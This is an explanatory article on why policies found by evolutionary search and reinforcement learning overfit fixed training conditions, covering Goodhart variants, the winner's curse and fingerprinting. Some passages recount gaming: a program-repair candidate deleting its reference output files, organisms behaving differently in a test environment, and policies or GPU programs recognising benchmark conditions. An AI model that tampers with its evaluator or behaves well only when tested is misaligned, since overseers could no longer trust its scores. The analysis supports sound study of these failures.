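# Overfitting to fixed training conditions in evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

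## What does it mean to overfit a set of training conditions, and why call it a Goodhart failure?

An automatic search procedure overfits to its training conditions when it scores many candidate solutions in a fixed set of situations and returns one that does well in those situations but poorly in others. This can happen wherever a computer improves something by trial and score. Evolutionary computation copies and mutates the better candidates, and reinforcement learning adjusts an agent according to the rewards it collects. In newer systems, a language model writes programs or prompts, and a script scores them and selects the best ones. Overfitting of this kind is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people aim at it.

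In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas evolved several kinds of controller for a simulated radio-controlled car and scored each one by how far round the track it had driven the car after 500 time steps. One kind was a small neural network whose only changing input was the clock, so it had no information about where the car or the walls were. The car started every run from the same spot at the same angle, and most searches still produced a controller that drove it into the walls at the right angle and speed to bounce it a little more than halfway round the track.

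Such a controller issues the same commands at the same moments whatever happens. If the car starts slightly to the left, or turned a few degrees, it hits the first wall differently and everything after that goes wrong. Togelius and Lucas expected small changes in the start to harm controllers that ignore the car's state, and they report that their experiments confirmed this. When they ran the search again with the starting position and angle varied at random, the bouncing trick disappeared. The best clock-driven controllers now averaged 0.17 on the fitness scale, against 2.72 with the fixed start, and mostly drove the car in circles. (The two scores come from separate searches, so the difference doesn't measure how much any one controller loses when its start changes.) The drop was much smaller for controllers with wall sensors, from 13.59 to 12.4, largely because the cars slowed down in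 corners.

Other experiments do test a finished controller in new settings. *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations* (2023) varied the robot's body instead of its starting point. On one task, a controller evolved on a single body struggled with more than half of the variations. Reynolds (1994) had already reported, in *Evolution of Corridor Following Behavior in a Noisy World*, that noise in the fitness tests discourages brittle strategies.

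### Scores, true and measured

A *policy*, written π, is whatever the search is optimising: a car controller, a neural network, a program, a prompt. A *condition*, written c, is one setting in which the policy gets a score, such as a starting position, a game level or a problem instance. Write s(π, c) for the score of policy π in condition c, averaged over chance if the run involves any. The search uses n *training conditions*, c₁ to cₙ, and the *training score* is the plain average over them:

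T(π) = (1/n) × [s(π, c₁) + s(π, c₂) + … + s(π, cₙ)]

In evolutionary work this average goes by the name of fitness. What people actually want is a high *true score*, the expected score over the whole distribution D of conditions that matter:

V(π) = E[s(π, c)], where c comes from D.

D is usually too large or open-ended to compute V, so researchers estimate V with *held-out conditions*, whose scores never influence the search. If H(π) is the average score on these conditions, the *generalisation gap* is T(π) − H(π).

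Suppose one policy scores 10 on each of five training levels and averages 4 on fifty fresh ones, which gives it a gap of 6. Another policy averages 5 on both sets, so its gap is zero. The second policy is better because it scores higher on the fresh levels, which weren't used for tuning, but a search that ranks candidates by T will discard it.

Two properties of T explain how this can happen. First, T is an unbiased estimate of V for a policy fixed before the training conditions are drawn from D, but it tends to overstate V when the search picks π because T(π) came out high. Second, T depends only on the conditions in the training set. Two policies that score alike on c₁ to cₙ have the same T however differently they behave elsewhere, so ranking by T cannot favour the more general one. If the search returns the general one anyway, that is because such policies happened to be easier to reach.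 With the racing car, n was 1, and driving could earn the same score as a well-timed series of crashes.

### Two loops that climb the same average

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers, describes evolution in a computer as replication, variation and selection. Selection uses a *fitness function*, an automated criterion for preferring some candidates over others. Togelius and Lucas used a very simple version of this process for their racing cars. They kept 100 controllers, and in each generation they scored them all, replaced the worse half with copies of the better half, and then made small random changes to all but the top two. Over 100 generations they did 10,000 scorings, and under the fixed regime all of them began from the same pixel.

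In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards as it goes along, and an update rule changes its parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The rule can use the reward at every step, whereas evolution typically uses one total per run. But the rule is still designed to increase T, which here is the expected total reward averaged over the levels or starting states in which the agent trains.

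The two approaches also overlap. OpenAI's *evolution strategies* describes a method that makes 100 randomly jittered copies of a policy's parameters, runs each copy, adds up its rewards, and forms the next parameters as a sum of the copies weighted by reward. The same procedure estimates the gradient of expected reward along 100 random directions. One can also read it as reinforcement learning in which a single "action" is producing a whole set of parameters. Under either description, a change to the policy survives if it raises average reward over the training conditions, regardless of its effect elsewhere.

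### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, extend this to optimisation in general. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Here the goal is V and the proxy is T. In their basic model, a regulator keeps only the states of a system whose proxy value is above a threshold. The car experiment did something close to this in each generation, with the median fitness as the threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship can break down.

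*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, then selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise, and the goal predictably falls short of the proxy. With a finite set of conditions, the noise comes from which conditions happened to be included. *evolving stable strategies* (2017), a blog post about evolving simulated walkers on random terrain, notes that a weak walker can survive a generation because it drew an easy map, and therefore averages every walker's score over 16 maps. A fixed set is worse in one respect, because it overrates the same policies in every generation, and scoring them again on the same conditions does not correct the error. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact metric.

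In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Poor car controllers that get further from the fixed start plausibly get further from other starts too, since any progress requires moving forward and turning. Among the best controllers, the remaining gains may come from the exact timing of a rebound off one particular wall. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares going from regressional to extremal Goodhart with going from interpolation to extrapolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

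*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention itself breaks the link. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines learned scores for language-model answers, gives answer length as an example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers tend to be both long and good. If so, increasing length alone produces longer answers of the same quality. The equivalent for training conditions would be an engineer seeing a policy fail on level 7 and writing a special rule for that level, which would raise T but barely change V.

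In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with its own goals exploits the choice of metric. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies. With a finite set of conditions, an adversarial policy would recognize the test and behave well only there. Something similar can happen without intent. Lehman and colleagues recount how Charles Ofria, trying to stop digital organisms from replicating faster, measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated those that outpaced their parents. He had left the inputs in the test environment unchanged, and organisms evolved that passed the test by halting replication when they received those inputs, while replicating quickly everywhere else. This fits the adversarial definition only loosely, since the organisms had no goals in the ordinary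 sense. The regressional and extremal mechanisms are enough to explain most overfitting to training conditions.

### Failures that resemble it

A search can also fail because the reward is wrong, even on the training conditions. In work published in 1994 and retold by Lehman and colleagues, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them by average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, some adding a somersault for extra distance. Testing them on new stretches of flat ground would not have exposed the problem, because they would have fallen just as fast there. The generalisation gap is about zero, but the result is still useless. Sims got better results by letting the energy of the initial stance dissipate before scoring any motion. For this reason, Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation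 and AI Safety*, distinguishes reward hacking, the exploitation of a badly specified fitness function, from robustness to distributional shift, which concerns behaviour in situations absent from training.

Overfitting can be hard to distinguish from a misspecified fitness function. In another of the collected anecdotes, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and ate every other one. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function. By the definitions above it looks more like overfitting, because the fitness function rewarded the right thing but the training presentations shared an accidental pattern. Shuffling the order solved the problem without changing the reward.

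Tampering with the evaluator is a separate problem. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving patches. In one set of experiments, its fitness function compared each program's output with ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken received perfect scores at once. One candidate had deleted all the ideal-output files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the fitness function gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others. T was then no longer an average of any program's performance. A candidate could have deleted extra test cases in the same place just as easily, so the way to prevent tampering is to keep the evaluator out of the candidates' reach.

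A policy can also remain competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal, which AI safety researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. For example, a robot might train only in mazes with the exit in the top right corner. In a maze with the exit elsewhere, it then navigates the corridors without a mistake but goes to the top right corner. This failure has the same cause as overfitting, since reaching the exit and reaching the corner earned the same training score. It also produces a generalisation gap, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the gap alone and have to look at what the policy does.

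### New conditions of the same kind, and of another kind

"Does it generalise?" can mean two different questions, which need different arguments. The first is whether a policy generalises to held-out conditions from the same distribution as the training conditions, such as new levels from the same generator or new starts from the same box on the track. This is a question about sampling, because the training conditions are a random sample of what the policy will face. For a fixed range of policies, a larger sample makes T a better guide to V.

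*Shifted conditions* come from a different distribution, and there the sampling argument gives out. A controller that has mastered every start on one track might fail on a different track, and ten thousand more starts on the old track would do little to settle it. Togelius and Lucas concede as much: to find out whether their cars drove well or had merely adapted to one track, they say, they would need to test on several. Any prediction about shifted conditions rests on some assumption about what the old and new settings have in common. (The shift in question is a shift in conditions. Extremal Goodhart involves a shift in the policies, and can occur even when the conditions come from exactly the same source as before.)

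*On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) instead distinguishes the terms by the size of the change, using "robustness" for relatively small departures from training and "generalization" for substantially different situations. This usage is natural for robots, but the size of a change does not determine whether it lies outside the training distribution.

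The racing car shows how easily the two questions can be confused. The random starts varied by up to 10 pixels horizontally, 30 pixels vertically and 30 degrees in angle, in either direction from the fixed start. The experimenters chose the fixed start rather than drawing it at random, so it is not strictly a sample of size one from the distribution of starts. *Maximizing adaptive power in neuroevolution* also compared fixed and varied starts, on pole-balancing tasks. It found that varied starts led to better generalisation in every case, and called the fixed-start result over-fitting.

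Often nobody has investigated either question. Lehman observes that experiments in evolutionary robotics do not always test a behaviour outside the exact situations it was trained in, in which case the training set is also the test set. He does not think this is necessarily a fault when the research question does not concern generalisation or deployment. But a high published fitness can then leave V unknown.

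### Is this only overfitting under another name?

A sceptic could object that the Goodhart label is unnecessary, because statisticians already call a fit that works only on its own data overfitting, and would measure it by T − H. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, comes close to this objection. Its author suspects that regressional Goodhart is merely the error one must expect when optimising through an imperfect correlation, and would rather keep Goodhart's name for unexpected failures. But the author allows that the error at the extremes may be larger than people naively expect, which would justify the label.

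The objection seems largely right about the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves list limited data, a familiar cause of overfitting, among the causes of extremal Goodhart effects in machine learning. But calling the failure a Goodhart effect draws attention to how hard the search optimises, whereas the generalisation gap is defined without reference to the number of candidates. Choosing the best of ten racing car controllers is very different from choosing the best of ten million, even if every controller is tested from the same single starting position. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy.

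Some evidence suggests that over-optimising a proxy can do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often lowers performance on the true objective, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. This finding applies to overfitting only by analogy, because overfitting involves a correct reward on too few conditions rather than an imperfect reward function. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a *weak* law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a *strong* law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the harmful outcome. For a search over policies, the discrepancy is T − V, so the question is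 how common policies are whose training scores far exceed their true scores.

The sceptic can still fairly reply that people who train neural networks already stop early because overfitting gets worse with more training. "Overfitting" is also the more exact word for the failure, since writers apply "Goodhart" equally to Sims's falling towers, which need a different remedy. "Goodhart" is useful mainly as a warning about scale, because a set of conditions that is good enough for comparing ten policies may be inadequate for choosing among a million.

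## Why does the best training score overstate how good a policy is?

Suppose a search tries 1,000 policies, and each succeeds in exactly half of the conditions that matter, so they all have a true score of 50%. If the search tests each policy in 10 training conditions, any one policy succeeds in all 10 with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets a perfect score is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. When that happens, the search returns a policy that scores 100% in training but fails half the time in new conditions.

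This effect is called the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that when a model is picked for having the best observed performance, that figure tends to overstate how well the model will do in general, and standard measures of uncertainty no longer apply to it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by their estimated value. In one of its examples, quoted on the forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are each worth exactly zero. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the bias comes entirely from keeping the highest.

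### More candidates, more luck

The size of the overstatement depends on the number of candidates, the number of conditions and how much scores vary. Suppose N policies all have the same true score V, and each policy's score has standard deviation s across conditions. A training score averaged over n independent conditions then has standard deviation s/√n. If n is large enough for the average to be roughly normal, each training score is V plus s/√n times a draw from the standard normal distribution. The best training score is then V plus s/√n times the largest of N such draws.

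How large is the largest draw? The probability that a standard normal draw exceeds z falls off roughly as e^(−z²/2), so among N draws about N × e^(−z²/2) should exceed z. This number drops to one when z = √(2 ln N), so the largest draw should be somewhere near there. Hence

best training score − V ≈ s × √(2 ln N / n).

The approximation √(2 ln N) overestimates the average of the largest of N draws, especially when N is small. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the true average is about 1.03 (Hu and Tang, 2026, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). For 1,000 candidates it gives 3.72, while the true average is 3.24.

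If 1,000 policies each succeed half the time, s is 0.5. With 100 conditions, the standard deviation of a training score is 0.05, so the best score averages 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.05, or about 66%. The approximate formula gives 69%. With 1,000 conditions, the best score would average about 55%.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, because it depends on the logarithm of that number. On 100 conditions, the best of ten equally good policies scores about 58%, and the best of a million scores about 74%. By the formula, squaring the number of candidates, say from 1,000 to a million, doubles the number of conditions needed to keep the overstatement the same.

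### When some policies really are better

Most searches do contain better and worse policies. Suppose true scores vary from policy to policy, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation t, and that the error in each training score is independent of the policy's true score. Training scores then have variance t² + s²/n, where the first term is skill and the second is luck. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line, and its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. The covariance of true score and training score is just t², since luck is independent of skill. So a policy with training score T has an expected true score of

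μ + [t² / (t² + s²/n)] × (T − μ).

This also holds for the leader, because the other policies' scores add no information about it once its own score is known. The fraction in square brackets is therefore the share of the leader's measured advantage that is real. Hu and Tang identify this relationship with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' superiority will appear in their offspring.

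Take 1,000 policies with an average true score of 50%, a spread in skill of t = 0.05, and s = 0.5 as before:

| Training conditions | Share of the lead that is real | Leader's training score | Leader's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | usually 100% | about 55% |
| 100 | 50% | about 73% | about 61% |
| 1,000 | 91% | about 67% | about 65% |

(For 10 conditions the normal formula would give the leader a training score above 100%, so the last two entries in that row come from counting successes directly.) The best of the 1,000 policies has a true score of about 66%. The search nearly finds it with 1,000 conditions but mostly doesn't with 10. Even with 10 conditions, the leader is about five points better than a policy picked at random, so selecting on a noisy score still helps, although the score is a very poor guide to how much.

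Hu and Tang compared this kind of model with real measurements. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites in each round, and scored every rewrite on a large held-out set of questions. They then split that set, picked the best rewrite on one part and measured its lead over the round's average on both. When they used 16 questions to pick, the lead on the other part was 1 to 51% of the lead on the first, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064. It tended to overestimate the share when a few rewrites were extremely bad, since these inflate the estimated spread in skill.

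### What the calculation assumes

The conditions have to be independent. Ten starting positions a pixel apart on a racing track are nearly the same test, so counting them as ten makes s²/n too small. The scores also have to be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when there are few conditions or when a policy either succeeds completely or earns almost nothing.

The candidates' errors should also be independent, but in the searches described earlier every candidate faces the same conditions. An unusually easy set of conditions raises every candidate's score, which adds to the generalisation gap but doesn't affect which candidate wins. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates therefore produces a winner's curse. In Hu and Tang's runs, that part made up about 44 to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains. Similar policies also tend to do well and badly in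 the same conditions, so 1,000 slight variations on one policy offer far fewer chances for a lucky score than 1,000 unrelated policies.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a result that the simple account doesn't explain. The experiment compared random search with CMA-ES for finding extra rewards that would help a reinforcement learning agent learn. CMA-ES is an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates its candidates around those that scored well. Each method scored 120 candidates, giving each candidate three training runs on each of two tasks. The top three from each method then got ten new runs per task. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower than before, by 0.096 to 0.179, which Metoyer tentatively reads as a winner's curse. All three random search finalists scored higher, by 0.022 to 0.108.

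Both groups had come out on top of 120 candidates, so both groups' scores should have fallen on the fresh runs. A difference in t may partly explain why they did not. Random search spreads its candidates widely, so its leaders are more likely to be really better, whereas CMA-ES chooses among near-equals. That would explain a smaller fall for random search, but not a rise. The two groups also used different random seeds for their fresh runs, and a favourable set could have raised the scores of all three random-search finalists. With only three finalists in each group, it is hard to say more.

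### When each candidate depends on earlier scores

The explanation so far would hold even if all the candidates had been fixed before any were scored. Evolution and reinforcement learning, however, modify policies that scored well, and a modified policy may keep whatever happened to suit the training conditions.

A search overstates its progress even if it tries one change at a time and keeps only those that improve the score. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a policy worse by one standard error, the typical size of the measurement error. Such a change still raises the measured score about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement overstates the change's effect by 1.53 standard errors on average, so a real loss of one standard error looks like a gain of about half of one.

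Repeating this selection on the same conditions has two opposing effects. The current policy's score already contains some luck, so a new policy that doesn't share that luck has to beat an inflated score, and fewer bad changes are accepted. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 reused questions, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in their model for fresh questions. But the overstatements accumulate. After 11 to 20 rounds, the gap between the surviving instruction's score on the reused questions and its held-out accuracy had grown by 13.6 points with 16 questions and by 1.7 points with 256.

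A stronger search could use the scores to work out what the training conditions are and design policies to suit them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, a paper mainly about language models writing GPU programs, sets a limit on how far any such strategy can go. The limit depends on how much information the scores pass back to the search. With probability at least 1 − β, no policy that the search tries has a true score more than r below its training score, where

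r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) ).

Here B is the payoff range, the highest possible score in a condition minus the lowest. k is the number of bits of feedback the search receives over its whole run, and β is the probability that the guarantee fails. N is now the number of training conditions (n in the earlier formulas), not the number of candidates. The conditions must be independent draws from the distribution that matters.

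The proof deals with the dependence on feedback by listing every candidate the search might try under every possible sequence of feedback. Once the search's own random choices are fixed, each new candidate depends only on the feedback so far, so the list could in principle be written before drawing any training conditions. With k bits of feedback, it has at most 2^(k+1) entries, including the starting policy. For each entry, the probability that the training score exceeds the true score by more than r is at most e^(−2Nr²/B²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities. Setting this bound equal to β/2^(k+1) makes the probability that this happens for any entry at most β, and solving for r gives the formula.

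The bound is closely related to the winner's curse formula. Scores confined to a range B have a standard deviation of at most B/2. Putting s = B/2 and 2^(k+1) candidates into that formula gives exactly Gallego's r, without the β term. The count now includes every candidate the search would have tried if the feedback had been different.

Gallego considers a search with 3 training conditions and 10 rounds, in which each round returns one bit indicating whether the new candidate beat the old one. With k = 10 and β = 0.05, r is about 1.33 times the payoff range, which guarantees nothing because no score can be off by more than the whole range. Reducing r to 0.1 of the range would take about 530 conditions. If each round instead returned three 64-bit numbers, k would rise to 1,920, and the same r would require about 67,000 conditions.

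By the same reasoning, a list of eleven policies chosen in advance would require about 270 conditions, roughly half as many as the ten one-bit rounds. A thousand one-bit rounds would require about 35,000 conditions, while a list of 1,001 policies chosen in advance would require only about 500. Evolution usually gets more than one bit per round. Choosing 50 survivors out of 100, as Togelius and Lucas did with their racing cars, can convey up to 96 bits per generation.

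These are worst-case figures, and a search that makes random changes to its policies surely exploits the feedback much less efficiently than the bound allows. But in general the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because Gallego also describes a search that achieves the same rate of inflation up to such a factor. That search relies on the assumption that a program can sort conditions into m equally likely types, perhaps by reading a size parameter, and can score either σ above or σ below some base level on each type.

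The search then takes the types in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on one type and badly on the other, and compares its score with that of a program that scores at the base level everywhere. This shows which type is more common among the training conditions. After m/2 comparisons, the search builds a final program that does well on the more common type in every pair and badly on the other. Since all types are equally common in the full distribution, the gains and losses cancel and the true score is exactly the base level, but the training score is higher by at least (σ/8) × √(m/N) on average. The proof requires at least four training conditions per type. With 48 conditions, 12 types and the largest possible σ, six comparisons guarantee an average inflation of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulations, the average was about 14 points.

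The amount of inflation depends on the assumption about how programs recognize conditions. Gallego also considers programs that can only pick out individual conditions by name, such as one exact problem size. If a program can name at most L conditions and none of them has a probability above p, the average inflation is at most 2σL√(p/N), which is tiny when conditions come from a very large and evenly spread set. Gallego compares this to playing a lottery with a handful of tickets. The limit doesn't apply to programs that sort conditions into broad ranges, because even a huge set of sizes can be split into "small" and "large".

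### When does the true score fall?

More searching can inflate the training score and still find a better policy. In the normal model above, it never makes the chosen policy worse on average. With 100 conditions and t = 0.05, the best of ten policies has a training score of about 61% and a true score of about 55%. For the best of a million, the figures are about 84% and 67%, so the gap nearly triples even though the true score rises.

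A fall in the true score would be the strong form of Goodhart's law, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang traced to long tails in the discrepancy between measure and goal. Most of their results assume that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and that only the candidates scoring highest on the measure are kept. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, then as selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy is exponentially distributed, the expected value of the goal rises to a plateau, which is the weak form of the law.

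The strong form appears when the discrepancy follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the goal lies between 0 and 1, moderate selection first finds candidates with high goal values. But as the threshold rises far above 1, only candidates with a huge discrepancy can pass it, and their goal values hardly affect their chances. The expected goal value then drops back to what it was with no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such heavy tails, even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may not justify keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates. If the goal has the heavier tail, the problem disappears, and the measure becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring candidates.

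If policies' scores have a fixed range and the training conditions are a random sample, ordinary sampling error can't have a power-law tail, so the mild case seems the natural starting point. The independence assumption is harder to defend. A policy that gets its training score by memorising details of the training conditions will tend to have a large discrepancy *because* it is bad elsewhere. If one candidate in 10,000 scores 100% on the training conditions and 20% on new ones, while the others are mediocre on both, a search through 100 candidates will almost certainly miss it and return a mediocre one. A search through 100,000 will almost certainly find it, and the champion's true score will drop to 20%.

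El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy depends on the goal, selection can drive the goal down without limit, even if the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal. They leave open how to apply their results to overfitting, since it isn't clear what distribution describes the parameters of a heavily optimised model.

Hu and Tang show that a search which keeps every apparent improvement can get steadily worse even when errors are normally distributed rather than heavy-tailed, if all the changes it tries are equally harmful. The search then accepts harmful changes because errors make them look like gains. Their model uses fresh conditions in every round. They saw a decline in early experiments with reused questions, but it did not recur in a larger, pre-registered study. In that study, the searches on the task in question ended 0.6 points below where they started, with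 a standard error of 0.7, while their scores on the selection questions rose by 12.5 points.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues tested directly whether the true reward falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They generated many small environments, such as grids and random networks of states, and drew two random reward functions for each. They used one as the true reward and blended the other into it in varying amounts to make ten imperfect proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which comprised 30,400 data points, counting any fall, however small. But they varied the reward function rather than the training conditions, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often too few conditions would cause a fall.

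### Scoring the champion again

A simple way to look for a winner's curse is to run the champion again. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite parts of standard reinforcement learning algorithms, so the search selected programs for training agents. Each search screened about 230 programs with short training runs, gave longer runs to the more promising ones, and chose a champion from the last five based on three full-length runs each. For nine tasks that used PPO and DQN, the researchers later reran the champions under the protocol they had used for the unmodified algorithms. On seven tasks, the champion scored 0.001 to 0.071 lower on a normalised scale than it had during selection, and on the other two it scored higher.

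Li and colleagues attribute the falls to having picked the maximum of many scores. Seven falls out of nine fit that explanation, but the count alone is weak evidence, because at least seven scores would fall about 9% of the time even if rises and falls were equally likely. The two rises are not very surprising, because the results of individual training runs can vary widely. On a robot-arm task in the same study, one evolved program earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different random seeds. The second round of scoring used the same tasks as the first, so a program that had specialised in its task could have kept its score.

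## What does a policy learn that works only on its training conditions?

A policy can specialise in its training conditions in several ways, and a test that catches one can miss another.

### Memorised action sequences

A policy can memorise a sequence of actions and ignore everything that happens, as the clock-driven racing cars did. This works when the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same start always lead to the same outcome. Games for the Atari 2600 console, a common test for reinforcement learning agents, are deterministic because the console had no source of randomness. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It records the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.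 After 50 million frames of the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a widely used neural network agent. It also beat DQN at Space Invaders but lost at the other three games in the comparison.

Machado and colleagues then repeated the experiment with *sticky actions*, in which the game had a 25% chance at every time step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score at Asterix fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Both agents also trained with sticky actions, so these scores measure how badly the Brute learns without determinism, not how much a sequence learned in the deterministic game would lose if sticky actions were added afterward.

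Hausknecht and Stone (2015) tested finished agents in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, comparing neural networks evolved on the deterministic games with networks evolved while a random action replaced the chosen one in 0.5% of frames. The networks evolved without noise scored higher when nothing was random, but their scores dropped drastically when random actions were introduced at that same rate. The networks evolved with noise tolerated it much better.

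A policy can memorise a deterministic environment, but it doesn't have to. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still outperformed the human baseline when sticky actions were switched on during training and evaluation, and its mean scores dropped only slightly.

### Recognising the condition

A policy can also use its observations and still learn behaviour that generalizes poorly. Suppose a search trains policies on five mazes with different layouts, each with walls of a different colour. New mazes come in the same five colours, equally often, but have other layouts. One policy follows the wall and reaches the exit in 95% of runs, in both old and new mazes. Another looks up the wall colour and follows a route stored for that colour. It always reaches the exit in the training mazes, but only 20% of the time in new ones.

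The lookup policy's training score is 100% and the wall-follower's is 95%, so a search that ranks policies by training score must put the lookup policy first. Nor does the search have to find the whole lookup table at once. It can start from wall-following and replace it with a stored route for one colour at a time:

| Colours with a stored route | Training score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
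| 1 | 96% | 80% |
| 2 | 97% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 99% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% |

Each replacement raises the training score by one point and lowers the true score by 15. Evolution would keep all of these changes, and so would any other method that accepts whatever raises the training score. The training gains aren't due to chance, so more runs in the same five mazes would only make the search select the worse policy more reliably.

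Behaviour that depends on recognising the training condition is called *fingerprinting*. A GPU program that checks for the exact problem sizes in its benchmark would be an example. The telltale feature can be easy to overlook. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Maps of which pixels influenced the agents highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that could see only the timer and scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. In a deterministic game, an agent can use the timer to tell how far along the level its character is, and therefore what to do next.

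When Song and colleagues blacked out the corner with the timer during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The improvement was real but modest. The timer was probably only one of many usable clues, since the maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances.

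To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks whose levels share the same underlying states, dynamics and rewards and differ only in what the agent sees. One part of each observation depends on the state in the same way in every level, while the other depends on it in a way that changes from level to level. They call the resulting failure *observational overfitting*.

Their simplest version uses a linear control problem, in which the best action is a fixed matrix P times the state s. The agent receives 100 numbers that encode s in the same way everywhere, and another 1,000 that encode it through a matrix W drawn at random for the level. With a single training level, the agent can decode s from either part, or take a share α of its action from the first part and the rest from the second:

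action = α P s + (1 − α) P WᵀW s = P s.

The two expressions are equal because WᵀW is the identity matrix, so every value of α gives the same training score. On a new level with matrix W′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P WᵀW′ s. Decoding with the old matrix no longer recovers the state, so only a policy with α = 1 still acts correctly. Song and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the dependence on the second part. In the full version, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

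They also added such inputs to standard simulated control tasks, with 10 training levels, 30 reliable inputs and 100 level-specific ones. Test reward improved noticeably during training on some tasks, such as balancing a pole and swimming, but not on others, so the harm these inputs do can depend on the task. On CoinRun, a platform game, most of the large image networks they trained on 100 levels scored a perfect 10 in training but between 3 and 6.5 on new levels.

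Random disturbances expose an agent that replays a fixed action sequence, but they may not expose a policy that recognises its level. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in grid mazes to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones. In one experiment, they flipped the sign of each training object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. No general rule could predict which objects were good, so an agent had to recognise the maze and recall its objects. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still earned about 2.0 of a possible 2.1 there, but scored below zero in test mazes.

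Zhang and colleagues then put overfitted agents back in their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions, or both, and the scores stayed high. An agent that knows where the good objects are in a maze can reach them from anywhere, and a repeated step barely disturbs it. Sticky actions can therefore detect overfitting in the Brute but not in these agents, whose overfitting showed only in unfamiliar mazes.

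### Patterns in the training set

Some policies exploit a pattern that the training conditions share, without distinguishing between the conditions at all. For example, some networks ate every other object because food and poison alternated. Lehman and colleagues add that these networks had almost no connections. They had evolved to do the opposite of what their last reward implied, which is much simpler than learning which objects are food.

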